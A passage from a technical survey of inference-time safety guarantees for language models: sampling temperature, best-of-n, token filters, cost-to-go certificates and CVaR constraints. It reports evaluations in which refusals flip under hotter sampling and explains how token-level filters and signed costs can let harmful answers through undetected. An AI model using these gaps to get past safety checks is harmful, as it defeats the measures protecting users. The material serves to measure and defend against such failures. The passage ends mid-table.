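because no answer's contribution can grow by more than a factor of M. Costs need no upper limit here, so this also covers severity scores. It fails for signed costs, since an answer with a negative cost may lose probability and stop offsetting the others. For a limit on the average over prompts, M has to be the largest ratio on any prompt.

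In the dominant refusal example, raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 gives a distance of 0.37 and a ratio of 19.5. The bounds on the probability of a harmful answer are 2% + 37% and 19.5 × 2%. Both equal the exact probability, 39%, because every harmful answer becomes more likely by the same factor and the only safe answer becomes less likely.

Checking the greedy answer gives a much weaker bound on harm when answers are long. Suppose the greedy answer to a prompt has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95 at T = 1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a developer checks that this answer is harmless, the probability of harm at T = 1 could still be as high as 99.4%. The likelihood ratio gives no useful bound either, because sampling can produce answers that greedy decoding never does, so the largest ratio, M, is infinite.

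Nucleus sampling does have a finite ratio. With a threshold of 0.95, each step keeps at least 95% of the probability, so rescaling multiplies a surviving token's probability by at most 1/0.95. Over 100 tokens the factor is at most

(1/0.95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 169

If the harm rate is 0.5% at T = 1, this ceiling allows a rate of up to 84% under nucleus sampling. A model reaches the maximum increase if, at each of 100 steps, it has a 95% chance of continuing a harmful answer and a 5% chance of breaking off with a warning that makes the answer harmless. At T = 1, it finishes without a warning 0.6% of the time. Nucleus sampling removes the warning at every step, so the answer is always harmful. Real models put nearly all the probability on one token at many steps, where nucleus sampling discards far less than 5%, so the true factor is often much smaller. A developer who has the token probabilities can compute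 it for each answer. With a threshold of 0.99, the harm rate over 100 tokens can rise by a factor of at most 2.7.

Raising the temperature above 1 has no comparable ceiling that holds for every model. At T = 2 a token with a probability of one in a million can become up to 1,000 times as likely in a single step, and rarer tokens can gain more. Small per-token changes also accumulate over an answer. So except for minor adjustments, it is usually better to sample new answers at the new setting and repeat the test than to rely on a transfer bound. (Someone who tests many settings and keeps the best-looking one also has to correct for the number tried.)

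### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection draws n drafts for the same prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Its transfer bound is much more useful, because it does not depend on the length of the answer. The chosen answer must be among the n drafts, so it can be harmful only if at least one draft is. If each independent draft is harmful with probability h, then

P(chosen answer is harmful) ≤ 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ ≤ n × h

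The same reasoning applies to any single answer y. It can be chosen only if it appears among the n drafts, which happens with probability at most n × π(y | x). The likelihood ratio is therefore at most n, so the mean of any non-negative measure of harm rises at most n-fold. This bound holds for any scorer, even one designed to pick the most harmful draft.

Within that bound, the harm rate depends heavily on the scorer. With four drafts for the pharmacy's alcohol question and h = 8%, picking one at random leaves the rate at 8%. A scorer that favors short, confident replies might always choose the bare "Yes" when it appears, which would raise the rate to 28%. A scorer that never picks a harmful draft when a safe one is available lowers it to 0.08⁴, about 0.004%. An operator who can't guarantee how the scorer will behave has to allow for a harm rate up to n times that of a single draft. To guarantee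 an average harm rate of 1% after choosing among 16 drafts, the rate for single drafts would have to be at most 0.0625%.

The bound is calculated from the harm probability at the sampling settings used to generate the drafts. Developers who select among drafts have a reason to raise the temperature, because near-identical drafts leave little to choose from. If they do, a harm rate measured at a lower temperature should not be used in the bound. The bound does not cover systems that merge several drafts into a new text, because that text may differ from every draft.

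### Measurements at different temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, without truncation, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the flip rate, the share of requests whose five answers at a given temperature did not all receive the same label.

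| Setting | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| T = 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

The average share of answers that carried a request's most common label fell from 0.977 under greedy decoding to 0.942 at T = 1. The rate of full compliance was also lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. *The Instability of Safety* suggests that hotter sampling may produce less coherent text, which the judge does not count as compliance. That is plausible, but the mix of requests could also explain the low rate. Requests for copyrighted text made up 112 of the 876 prompts, and models complied with them 45.9% of the time. If compliance was the most common response to many of these, a higher temperature would reduce it there while making refusals less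 reliable elsewhere. Average compliance could then fall even as responses to individual requests became less predictable.

A move from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip, so a flip does not always produce a harmful answer. With all temperatures pooled, 24.9% of requests flipped, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance was counted as refusal.

The greedy row should be zero in theory, but graphics processors can round slightly differently from run to run, and a tiny difference can change which token ranks highest. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical greedy answers to 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 17.6%. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy flips happened because the judge gave different labels to identical text.

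One greedy answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five greedy answers 98.7% of the time, while a single answer at T = 1 matched the majority label at that temperature only 90.3% of the time. Greedy testing is efficient only for predicting other greedy answers.

Howard and colleagues tested newer models at higher temperatures. They gave 2,650 prompts to seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models, and looked at the prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. At T = 2, 84% to 98% of sampled answers to those prompts were still refusals, depending on the model and test set. Across ten samples per prompt, 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest of the seven, kept the lowest share of its refusals, so neither size nor a recent release date seems to guarantee stability. About half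 the prompts were ones a model should answer, so some of the lost refusals were mistakes, and these percentages overstate the rise in harm.

Sampling undermines refusals early in the answer. In Howard and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B at T = 2, 43% of samples departed from the greedy refusal within four tokens. Their remedy starts each answer greedily. If the opening matches a known refusal, the system finishes and returns the greedy answer. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples normally. The share of refused prompts that produced a coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, and the typical delay for other prompts grew by 2% to 4%. If the greedy answers it returns are harmless, this rule cannot raise any prompt's harm probability, because all other prompts keep their original output distribution. It also doesn't reduce the risk from harmful requests that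 the model already answers under greedy decoding, because those are still sampled normally.

Other 2026 results mostly point to more harm at higher temperatures, though the increase is not steady. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested a version of OLMo-3-7B with a nucleus threshold of 0.9. The share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% from greedy decoding to T = 1, differences that could easily be noise. It then rose to 8.3% at T = 1.3 and fell to 5.7% at T = 1.6. By T = 1.6, the model fulfilled no requests on another safety test, which the paper attributes to degenerate text rather than safer behaviour. The prompt with the meaningless fragments showed the same pattern. Howard and colleagues used truncation rules that keep text coherent at high temperatures, and with such rules harm may keep rising at temperatures where it would otherwise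 fall.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on models that reason before they answer generally succeeded more often as temperature, the nucleus threshold or k increased. Temperature had the largest effect, with a marked rise in attack success at temperatures above 0.8 on one test set. The two models tested had already received the paper's own safety training. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also found that failure rates rose with temperature. Nearly all this evidence comes from models small enough for outsiders to run, so the percentages may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

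### When providers fix the setting

Customers can no longer choose the sampling settings for many commercial models. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 state that Claude Opus 4.1 does not accept a temperature and a nucleus threshold together. According to OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 silently ignores any temperature, nucleus threshold or value for k that a customer sends. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for that model. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a customer's post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an error message in which gpt-5-nano rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows only the default of 1. Another post there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters, although GPT-5.2 accepts them with its reasoning turned off.

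A fixed temperature prevents users from moving the model to a setting that nobody tested. It also means that an outsider who samples answers through the public service measures the policy that customers get, even without knowing the temperature. But the results can be hard to interpret and repeat. If a service ignores the requested temperature without an error message, a tester who asks for 0 will wrongly report the results as greedy. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a safety evaluation, sets the temperature to 0 wherever it can and otherwise relies on the provider's "default deterministic or low-randomness inference settings". That description would not fit gpt-5-nano, whose only permitted temperature is 1. Differences between models tested this way may partly reflect the difference between greedy decoding and sampling.

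If a provider changes a hidden setting, earlier test results may no longer apply, and customers have no direct way to notice. Outsiders also cannot use the transfer bounds without token probabilities, which they need to compute the likelihood ratio. According to an error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, OpenAI's service does not return these probabilities for reasoning models. In that case, only the provider can calculate how far a new setting has moved the distribution of answers.

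## Guarantees per token and guarantees per answer

Most safety methods that work during generation act on one token at a time, as temperature does, but users receive whole answers. Anyone who relies on a per-token limit therefore has to convert it into a limit on the whole answer. This is simple when harm happens at an identifiable token, but much harder when harm depends on how the tokens combine.

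### How per-step limits add up

Suppose that an answer is still harmless after some number of tokens, and that the next token makes it harmful with probability at most ε, whatever the text so far (the prefix). The answer then gets through T steps unharmed with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, so

P(harmful answer) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ T × ε

If the chance of harm is exactly 10⁻⁴ at each of 1,000 tokens, the answer has about a 9.5% chance of being harmful. Over 30,000 tokens, a plausible length for a model that reasons extensively before it answers, the chance is 95%. The tokens don't have to be independent, because the limit applies after every possible prefix.

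The simpler expression, T × ε, is a union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. To keep the harm probability of a 1,000-token answer at or below 10⁻³ this way, an operator who treats all steps equally has to keep the harm probability of each step at or below 10⁻⁶. Since sampling tends to undermine refusals in the first few tokens, an operator might instead allot half of the 10⁻³ to the first ten tokens and half to the remaining 990.

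The conversion doesn't work in reverse. A model with a harm probability of 10⁻³ per answer may have one opening that it uses once in 1,000 answers and that always leads to harm. The pharmacy assistant's harm probability on the alcohol question is 8%, but rises to 80% after the token "Yes". A limit that holds after every prefix is therefore much stricter than the same limit on the whole answer.

Distances between models add up over steps too. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average of ln(p/q) over outputs drawn from p. The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and this gives the chain rule

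KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t E[KL(p_t ‖ q_t)]

where p_t and q_t are the two models' next-token distributions after the same prefix, and the expectation runs over prefixes drawn from p.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule to limit the copying of copyrighted text. The method combines a capable "risky" model, whose training data may include protected books, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. At each step the combined distribution stays as close as possible to the risky model's, but its KL divergence from the safe model's may not exceed an allowance. If the allowances sum to K, the divergence of the whole answer is at most K for every prompt. Steps where the two models agree use little of their allowance, and the method carries the rest forward. If the risky model seems to have memorised the prompt, the method allows less divergence at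 the start of the answer. On passages from 16 novels, with six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the risky model and the safe one.

The guarantee limits a distance, and a small distance can still leave room for a lot of harm. Sorting all answers into harmful and harmless cannot increase a KL divergence. So if the safe model has a harm probability of q, the combined model's harm probability h must satisfy

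h ln(h/q) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − q)) ≤ K

If the safe model's rate q is one in a million and K is 1, or 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens, then h can be nearly 10%. Cutting K to 0.01 lowers the maximum h to about 0.16%, which is still about 1,600 times q.

### What a token check misses

The limit ε in the first formula takes the whole prefix into account. Many practical checks, such as a list of forbidden words or a score for the newest stretch of text, use much less. They can pass every token of a harmful answer, because the harm may lie in the combination. "Two tablets" is a normal dose and "every hour" is a normal interval for some eye drops, but "two tablets every hour" could be an overdose. The question matters too, since "yes" is a fine reply when someone asks about Sunday opening but a dangerous reply to the question about alcohol. Checking larger units helps, but a filter that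 verifies each claim separately, like the one in *C-SafeGen* (2026), can still miss harm that arises only when two acceptable claims are combined.

Blocking a token also shifts its probability to other tokens. Researchers have studied this effect closely for structured output, where a program needs text in a strict format such as valid code. In grammar-constrained decoding, the system masks every token that could not lead to a valid text and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that this guarantees a valid result, but that each decision is local because the mask depends only on whether a token can still lead to a valid text, not on how likely the model is to produce one from there. The resulting distribution differs from the model's own distribution restricted to valid texts. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) credits this observation to Park and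 colleagues, who proposed grammar-aligned decoding in 2024 to correct the difference.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar accepts 17 of them: 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1. Each valid string should have a probability of 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, because both are allowed. After a 0, only zeros are valid, so 00000 appears half the time.

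The correct rule weights each token by what is likely to follow. If F is the probability that the model, left to itself, will complete a prefix into a valid text, the next token v should have probability

p(v | prefix) × F(prefix, v) / F(prefix)

For an initial 0, this is (1/2 × 1/16) ÷ 17/32 = 1/17. Computing F exactly is impractical for a real model. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the 2024 method starts from an overestimate of F and lowers it as it samples invalid texts.

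The same distortion can defeat a safety filter. A model might open its answer to a risky question in one of two ways, with equal probability. The first always leads to a harmless answer and the second to a harmful one, which contains a forbidden word 99% of the time. If the filter masks that word during sampling, every answer with the second opening is still harmful but no longer contains the word. The harm probability stays at 50%, and harmful answers that the filter can't detect become a hundred times as common. Discarding any complete answer that contains the word and starting again would lower the harm probability to about 1%. That takes about two drafts per answer on average in this case, but far more when few drafts pass.

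### Predicting the final cost from a prefix

A better token check would estimate the cost-to-go V of a prefix, which is the expected cost of the finished answer if the model continues as usual. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) restates the usual expected-cost constraint as a limit on the average cost-to-go before the first token. For the pharmacy's alcohol question, V starts at 0.08, then falls to 0 after "No" or rises to 0.80 after "Yes". The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, is again 0.08.

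A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale. If the expected next value is never higher than the current one, it is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality limits how far a supermartingale can climb, provided that it is never negative:

P(V ever reaches a) ≤ V₀ / a

Here V₀ is the starting value of V. In the pharmacy example, the chance that V ever reaches 0.80 is at most 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%, which is exactly the chance of the token "Yes".

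Any non-negative function can serve as a certificate in place of the exact cost-to-go if it meets the safety conditions in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026). Its expected next value must not exceed its current value outside the harmful states, it must be at least 1 in every harmful state, and it must start below 1. The probability of harm is then at most the starting value, however many steps follow.

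This avoids multiplying by T only if the function's expected next value is never higher than its current value. If the function may rise by h per step on average, T steps add T × h to the bound, so a slack of 10⁻⁶ over 1,000 steps adds 10⁻³, just as in the union bound. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) handles such increases by shifting and scaling the function until it is a supermartingale. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) builds on a stronger certificate, the repulsing supermartingale. It must drift away from the unsafe region on average, and the chance of ever reaching that region then shrinks exponentially with the starting point's distance from it.

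These certificates come from control theory and program verification, where a solver can often check the conditions for every state of a known system. For a language model, each prefix is a separate state, and nobody can check them all. Developers instead train a network to estimate the cost-to-go.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use such an estimate to filter tokens. Their value is the probability that the finished answer will be safe, which equals 1 minus the cost-to-go when costs are 0 or 1. At each step the filter removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest. They prove that, with the exact value, filtering never lowers the probability of a safe answer and keeps it at c or above after every prefix the model can reach.

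The exact value would give much more than that. A complete answer has a value of 0 if it is harmful and 1 if it is not, so the filter would block any final token that makes the answer harmful. The filter also could not get stuck, because the value of a prefix is the average over its possible next tokens, so if the prefix passes, at least one next token passes too. As long as some first token passes, no harmful answer is possible at any threshold above zero. In the pharmacy example, "Yes" has a value of 0.20. A threshold of 0.5 blocks it, while a threshold of 0.1 lets it through but then stops the answer from ending without the warning. Harm is zero in both cases, so any harm that gets past a real filter of this kind comes from errors in the estimate.

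The main statistical guarantee that Einbinder and colleagues offer concerns a different mistake, which is interfering with an answer that would have been safe anyway. If p is the probability of a safe answer to a given prompt, Ville's inequality gives

P(value ever falls below c, given a safe answer) ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

For the alcohol question, with p = 0.92 and c = 0.5, the bound is 8.7%. The true figure is 2.2%, the share of safe answers that begin with "Yes" and then include a correction. If the value is estimated, the martingale property can fail, and so can the bound. Einbinder and colleagues restore control of this error rate with conformal risk control, which tunes c on held-out safe answers. This tuning does not control harm, because safe answers provide no information about how many harmful ones go undetected.

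A hard threshold tolerates some error. If the estimate is off by at most 0.1, the filter is unaffected unless some token's true value lies within 0.1 of the threshold. The usual alternative multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where V now denotes the value. With λ = 10, an error of that size can shift the next-token distribution by up to 0.46 in total variation distance. Einbinder and colleagues also report a better trade-off between safety, helpfulness and closeness to the original model than with other steering methods.

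### A harm budget as part of the state

Instead of predicting future harm, a system can keep an account of past harm. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, introduced this idea for reinforcement learning in general, with the aim of meeting constraints with probability one rather than on average. The system starts with a budget d and subtracts each step's cost, so the remaining budget z follows

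z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t, with z₀ = d

The full version adds a discount factor. The policy also takes z as an input, so it can act more cautiously when little is left.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, adapted the method to language models under the name InferenceGuard. They leave the task objective unchanged while z is above zero and make the penalty infinite when z is zero or less. The safety proof is that any policy with a positive chance of exhausting the budget would have an infinite expected penalty, so a policy with a finite expected penalty stays within the budget with probability one, or "almost surely".

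The proof assumes that safety costs are never negative, so a spent budget cannot recover, that some policy can answer the prompt within the budget, and that the system finds the optimal policy. InferenceGuard only approximates that policy. It extends the answer in blocks of 32 tokens, samples 128 continuations, and keeps the best quarter. A separate network with about 0.7 billion parameters, the critic, predicts whether an unfinished answer will end within the budget, because the remaining budget alone does not indicate future costs. If no continuation passes, the system tries once more and then continues with what it has. The penalty for breaking the budget is also large but finite. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking the budget adds an expected penalty of only 0.1, which a sufficiently helpful answer could outweigh.

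Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with a budget of 10. The table gives results for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training.

| Method | Mean cost | Answers within budget | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Best of 500 drafts, penalty on cost (λ = 5) | −1.27 | 52.2% | 145 |
| Best of 500 drafts, budget rule | 0.42 | 65.7% | 145 |
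| InferenceGuard without critic | −0.63 | 88.1% | 65 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |

The two best-of-500 rows show how a low average differs from a limit on each answer. The penalty on cost gave a much lower mean cost than the budget rule but left more answers over budget. For Beaver-7B-v3, which had already gone through Safe RLHF, InferenceGuard with the critic raised the share of answers within budget from 75.9% to 100%.

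About 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget, so the practical system does not achieve the theorem's guarantee. Beaver's 100% means that every answer was within budget according to a learned cost model, and Ji and colleagues used such a model both to guide the search and to grade the results. If 90% of the drafts for some prompt are harmful, and the cost model passes every harmless draft and 2% of the harmful ones, then 15% of the drafts that pass are harmful, although all of them are within budget. A search that keeps sampling until a draft passes will sometimes return one of these harmful drafts, and the guarantee will still hold almost surely in terms of the score.

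The negative mean costs in the table also conflict with the assumption behind the proof. If a harmless introduction costs −8 and a dangerous passage then costs +15, the total is 7 and the answer stays under a budget of 10. This is the earlier offsetting problem with signed costs, but within a single answer. Setting negative costs to zero would remove it, but the results would then need to be measured again.

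### Decoding with a Lagrangian penalty

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), proposed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, has the more modest aim of applying Safe RLHF's expected-cost constraint without changing the model's weights. LARA replaces the reward r with r − λc and chooses λ once, using sampled answers to a small set of calibration prompts. The ideal policy for a given λ is the reweighted reference model described by Liu and colleagues. Its expected cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ at which the cost meets the limit. The theory assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit, and that the calibration prompts resemble those in use.

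The penalty fits best-of-n selection most naturally, because a judge can score complete drafts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes the expected-cost interpretation as exact in this case. That seems slightly too strong, since best-of-n selection only approximates the reweighted policy for which the calibration finds λ. The approximation was good enough in the experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, where values of λ below the calibrated one violated the cost limit and values above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

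LARA also bounds the error in estimating λ from a finite sample, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Part of it grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and costs divided by β, the strength of the penalty for straying from the reference model. Even with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ at most 1 and β = 1, reducing that part to 0.1 would take about 240 million sampled answers per calibration prompt.

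For decoders that choose one token at a time, LARA is only a heuristic. The exact rule would multiply each token's probability by the average of exp[(r − λc)/β] over all possible continuations, which plays the role that F did for grammars. Token-level methods replace this average with a score that takes less compute. ARGS applies a reward model trained on full answers to unfinished ones, while CD-Q trains a function to predict the final reward from a prefix. CD-Q was the strongest of the three token-level methods in the comparison, but the learned judges rated all three as less helpful than the model they started from.

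According to the learned judges, best-of-n with the calibrated λ had the best trade-off on 1,024 test prompts among the methods that don't change the model's weights, though Safe RLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, changing λ made almost no difference to best-of-n. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* attributes this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned judges. This explanation may well be right, but the learned judges come from the research group that produced the training data for LARA's cost model, so part of the improvement they measured could reflect errors they share with that model.

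### Nested risk and whole-answer risk

CVaR, the mean cost within a chosen worst share of outcomes, can apply either to the total cost of an answer or to each step in turn. The two versions can give very different numbers. Suppose an answer has two independent steps, each with a cost of 1 at probability 0.1 and no cost otherwise. The total is 2 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.18. The worst 10% of answers therefore consists of the 1% that cost 2 and another 9% that cost 1:

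(0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.10 = 1.1

Nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the last step. The worst 10% of outcomes at the second step have a mean cost of 1. Adding this 1 to each possible cost of the first step and again taking the mean of the worst 10% gives 1 + 1 = 2. In effect, this treats a bad outcome at the first step as if it were always followed by a bad outcome at the second, although both steps go badly only 1% of the time. The difference between nested CVaR and the CVaR of whole answers grows with the number of steps. Over 1,000 such steps, nested CVaR is 1,000, while the worst 10% of whole answers have a mean cost of about 117.

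Standard step-by-step optimization works with nested measures because the risk after each step depends only on the current state. With whole-answer CVaR, the best next move can also depend on the costs so far, unless the state includes them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) prefer nested measures for this reason in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, and describe them as more conservative.

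Nested CVaR is usually at least as high as whole-answer CVaR, but not always. Suppose an answer can begin with a common opening, with probability 0.9, or a rare one, with probability 0.1. After the common opening, 2% of answers have a harm score of 1 and the rest score 0. After the rare opening, every answer scores 0.3. Nested CVaR for the worst 10% is 0.2 after the common opening and 0.3 after the rare one. The overall figure is 0.3, because the rare opening accounts for the worst 10% at the first step. But the worst 10% of whole answers includes all those that score 1, which are 1.8% of the total, and the rest of that group score 0.3, so its mean is 0.43. An operator therefore can't assume that a limit on nested CVaR also limits whole-answer CVaR at the same level.

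Zhang and colleagues apply nested risk to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Their version, Ra-DPO, adds a term for how far the trained model has drifted from its reference model. At each position in the text, Ra-DPO calculates a risk measure of ln(π_ref/π), instead of the mean, over the tokens the reference model might choose, then sums the results over the answer. The risk measure is either CVaR or an entropic risk measure, which gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight. In tests with GPT-2 Large on film reviews and with two Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data, models trained with Ra-DPO mostly drifted less than those trained with earlier token-level methods, while distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones at least as well.

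These experiments measure drift, accuracy and win rates rather than harm, and a model can become more harmful with little drift. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful token from one in a billion to 1% and lowers all others in proportion. Drift is averaged over the reference model's tokens, and that model almost never picks the harmful one, so the drift at this step is only about 0.01, with or without CVaR. The divergence that He and colleagues limit is averaged over the new model's tokens and is about 0.15 for the same change. Neither measure helps if the reference model is already harmful.

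### Sequences of actions

An agent is a model that carries out tasks through actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Harm probability accumulates over actions as it does over tokens. If each action has a conditional harm probability of 10⁻⁴, a task of 50 actions has a harm probability of about 0.5%. Harm from combinations of actions is perhaps an even bigger problem. For example, an agent's job may include reading a confidential file and emailing a supplier, but emailing the file to the supplier would leak confidential information.

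A chat service can hold back a finished answer, check it as a whole and discard it if it fails. An agent may send an email before its task is complete, so checking the full sequence of actions afterward is too late unless the agent first runs the task in a simulation. The cost-to-go is also harder to estimate for agents, because the estimate must average over the responses of other people and systems as well as the model's own choices.

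A harmless action can still leave an agent with no safe way to finish its task. For example, an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system may cause damage whether it stops or continues. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this problem for robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its method tracks the remaining safety budget and favours actions from which the robot can still complete the task within that budget. The method assumes that the original policy has some chance of completing the task safely, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero.

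*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* restricts its formal bound to a single decision with a fixed history. Extending the bound to a full sequence would require controlling how errors accumulate, because each action changes the history, the options and the safe continuations at the next decision. A union bound could do this if the per-decision limit held for every history the agent might reach. Tests cover only some of those histories, and an early mistake can take the agent into an untested one. The operator also has to decide where a sequence ends, because an agent given a new harm budget of 10 units for each task can stay within it every time and still cause 1,000 units of harm over 100 tasks.

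## Training constraints that limit the tail

Developers can also address rare, severe outputs during training by replacing the mean in the expected-cost constraint with a quantity that depends more on the worst outputs. Some of these quantities ignore part of the harm. The result also depends on whether "the worst outputs" means the worst across all prompts or the worst for each prompt.

### Measures of the tail

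Rank a model's outputs from lowest to highest cost, and let Q(q) be the cost at level q. Q(0.95), for example, is the smallest cost that at least 95% of outputs do not exceed. This quantile is the 95% value at risk, or VaR. CVaR is the average of Q over the worst share α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from 1 − α to 1

The table compares two models with the same mean cost.

| Model | Mean | 95% VaR | CVaR of the worst 5% |
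|---|---|---|---|
| Every output costs 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2% of outputs cost 1, the rest 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 |

The second model's VaR is zero, even though some of its outputs are harmful, because those outputs all lie beyond the 95% point. It would still be zero if each had a harm of one million instead of 1. CVaR includes them because it averages harm over the worst 5% of outputs. These are the 2% with a harm of 1 and another 3% with a harm of 0, so the CVaR is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4.

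That extra 3% is easy to get wrong. CVaR is often defined as the mean of all costs at or above the VaR. Here the VaR is 0, so that mean includes every output and equals 0.02. Counting only costs strictly above the VaR gives 1. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) points out that most definitions agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps, as it does when a judge scores 0 or 1. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* explains that CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the VaR, which here means counting only 3 of the 98 percentage points at zero. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which describes CVaR as a safety constraint for reinforcement learning, equates the conditional mean with the average of the quantiles, but the two are equal only when there is no such jump.

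VaR can also be misleading when harms add up. If each of two independent answers has a 4% chance of causing 1 unit of harm, each has a 95% VaR of 0. But the chance that at least one is harmful is 7.8%, so their total has a 95% VaR of 1. The CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs, which is one of the requirements for what the finance literature calls a coherent risk measure.

For training, the most useful expression is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which its two authors introduced for financial portfolios:

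CVaR_α(c) = min over η of { η + E[(c − η)₊] / α }

Here (c − η)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a trial threshold η, or zero if it doesn't. The minimum occurs when η equals the VaR. For the second model, η = 0 gives 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, while η = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.7. The expectation is an average over all outputs, so a training algorithm can adjust η and the model together without first identifying which outputs are in the tail.

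Any fixed η gives an upper bound on CVaR. Setting it to zero gives

CVaR_α ≤ E[c₊] / α

where c₊ is the cost with negative values replaced by zero. For non-negative costs, this is the earlier bound, the mean divided by the worst share.

When every cost is 0 or 1, CVaR adds no information beyond the harm rate h. It equals h/α when h is below α and 1 otherwise, so limiting the CVaR of the worst 5% to 0.1 is the same as limiting the harm rate to 0.5%. If costs are non-negative, CVaR can add information only when severity is graded and α is smaller than the share of outputs with a nonzero cost. Suppose a third model's harmful outputs have a cost of 10 each but make up only 0.2% of the total. Its mean cost is again 0.02, and the CVaR of its worst 5% is again 0.4 because the worst 5% contains all the harm. The CVaR of its worst 0.1%, however, is 10 instead of 1.

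A spectral risk measure averages all the quantiles, using weights w(q) that never decrease toward the costly end and that integrate to 1:

ρ_w = ∫ w(q) Q(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

In a spectral risk measure, equal weights on all quantiles give the mean, while weights of zero below the 1 − α quantile and 1/α above it give CVaR. VaR isn't a spectral risk measure, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the outputs beyond it. Other spectral measures increase the weight gradually. With w(q) = 2q, for example, the worst output gets twice the average weight, compared with 20 times for the CVaR of the worst 5%.

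First-order stochastic dominance compares whole distributions. One model's costs are stochastically smaller than another's if its VaR, Q(q), is no higher at any level q, or equivalently if it is no more likely to exceed any given cost. Its mean and all its spectral measures are then no higher either. But many pairs of models cannot be ranked this way. In the table, the second model is less likely than the first to exceed a cost of 0.01 but more likely to exceed 0.5, so neither dominates. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen et al., 2026) generalises the concept so that any two distributions can be compared.

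### Where to take the tail

How harmful an output is depends on both the prompt and the answer the model samples, so "the worst 1%" can mean different things. For example, models A and B from the earlier comparison have the same average harm rate of 0.001, but A's harm is spread evenly over 1,000 prompts, while B's is all on one.

| CVaR of the worst 1% | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
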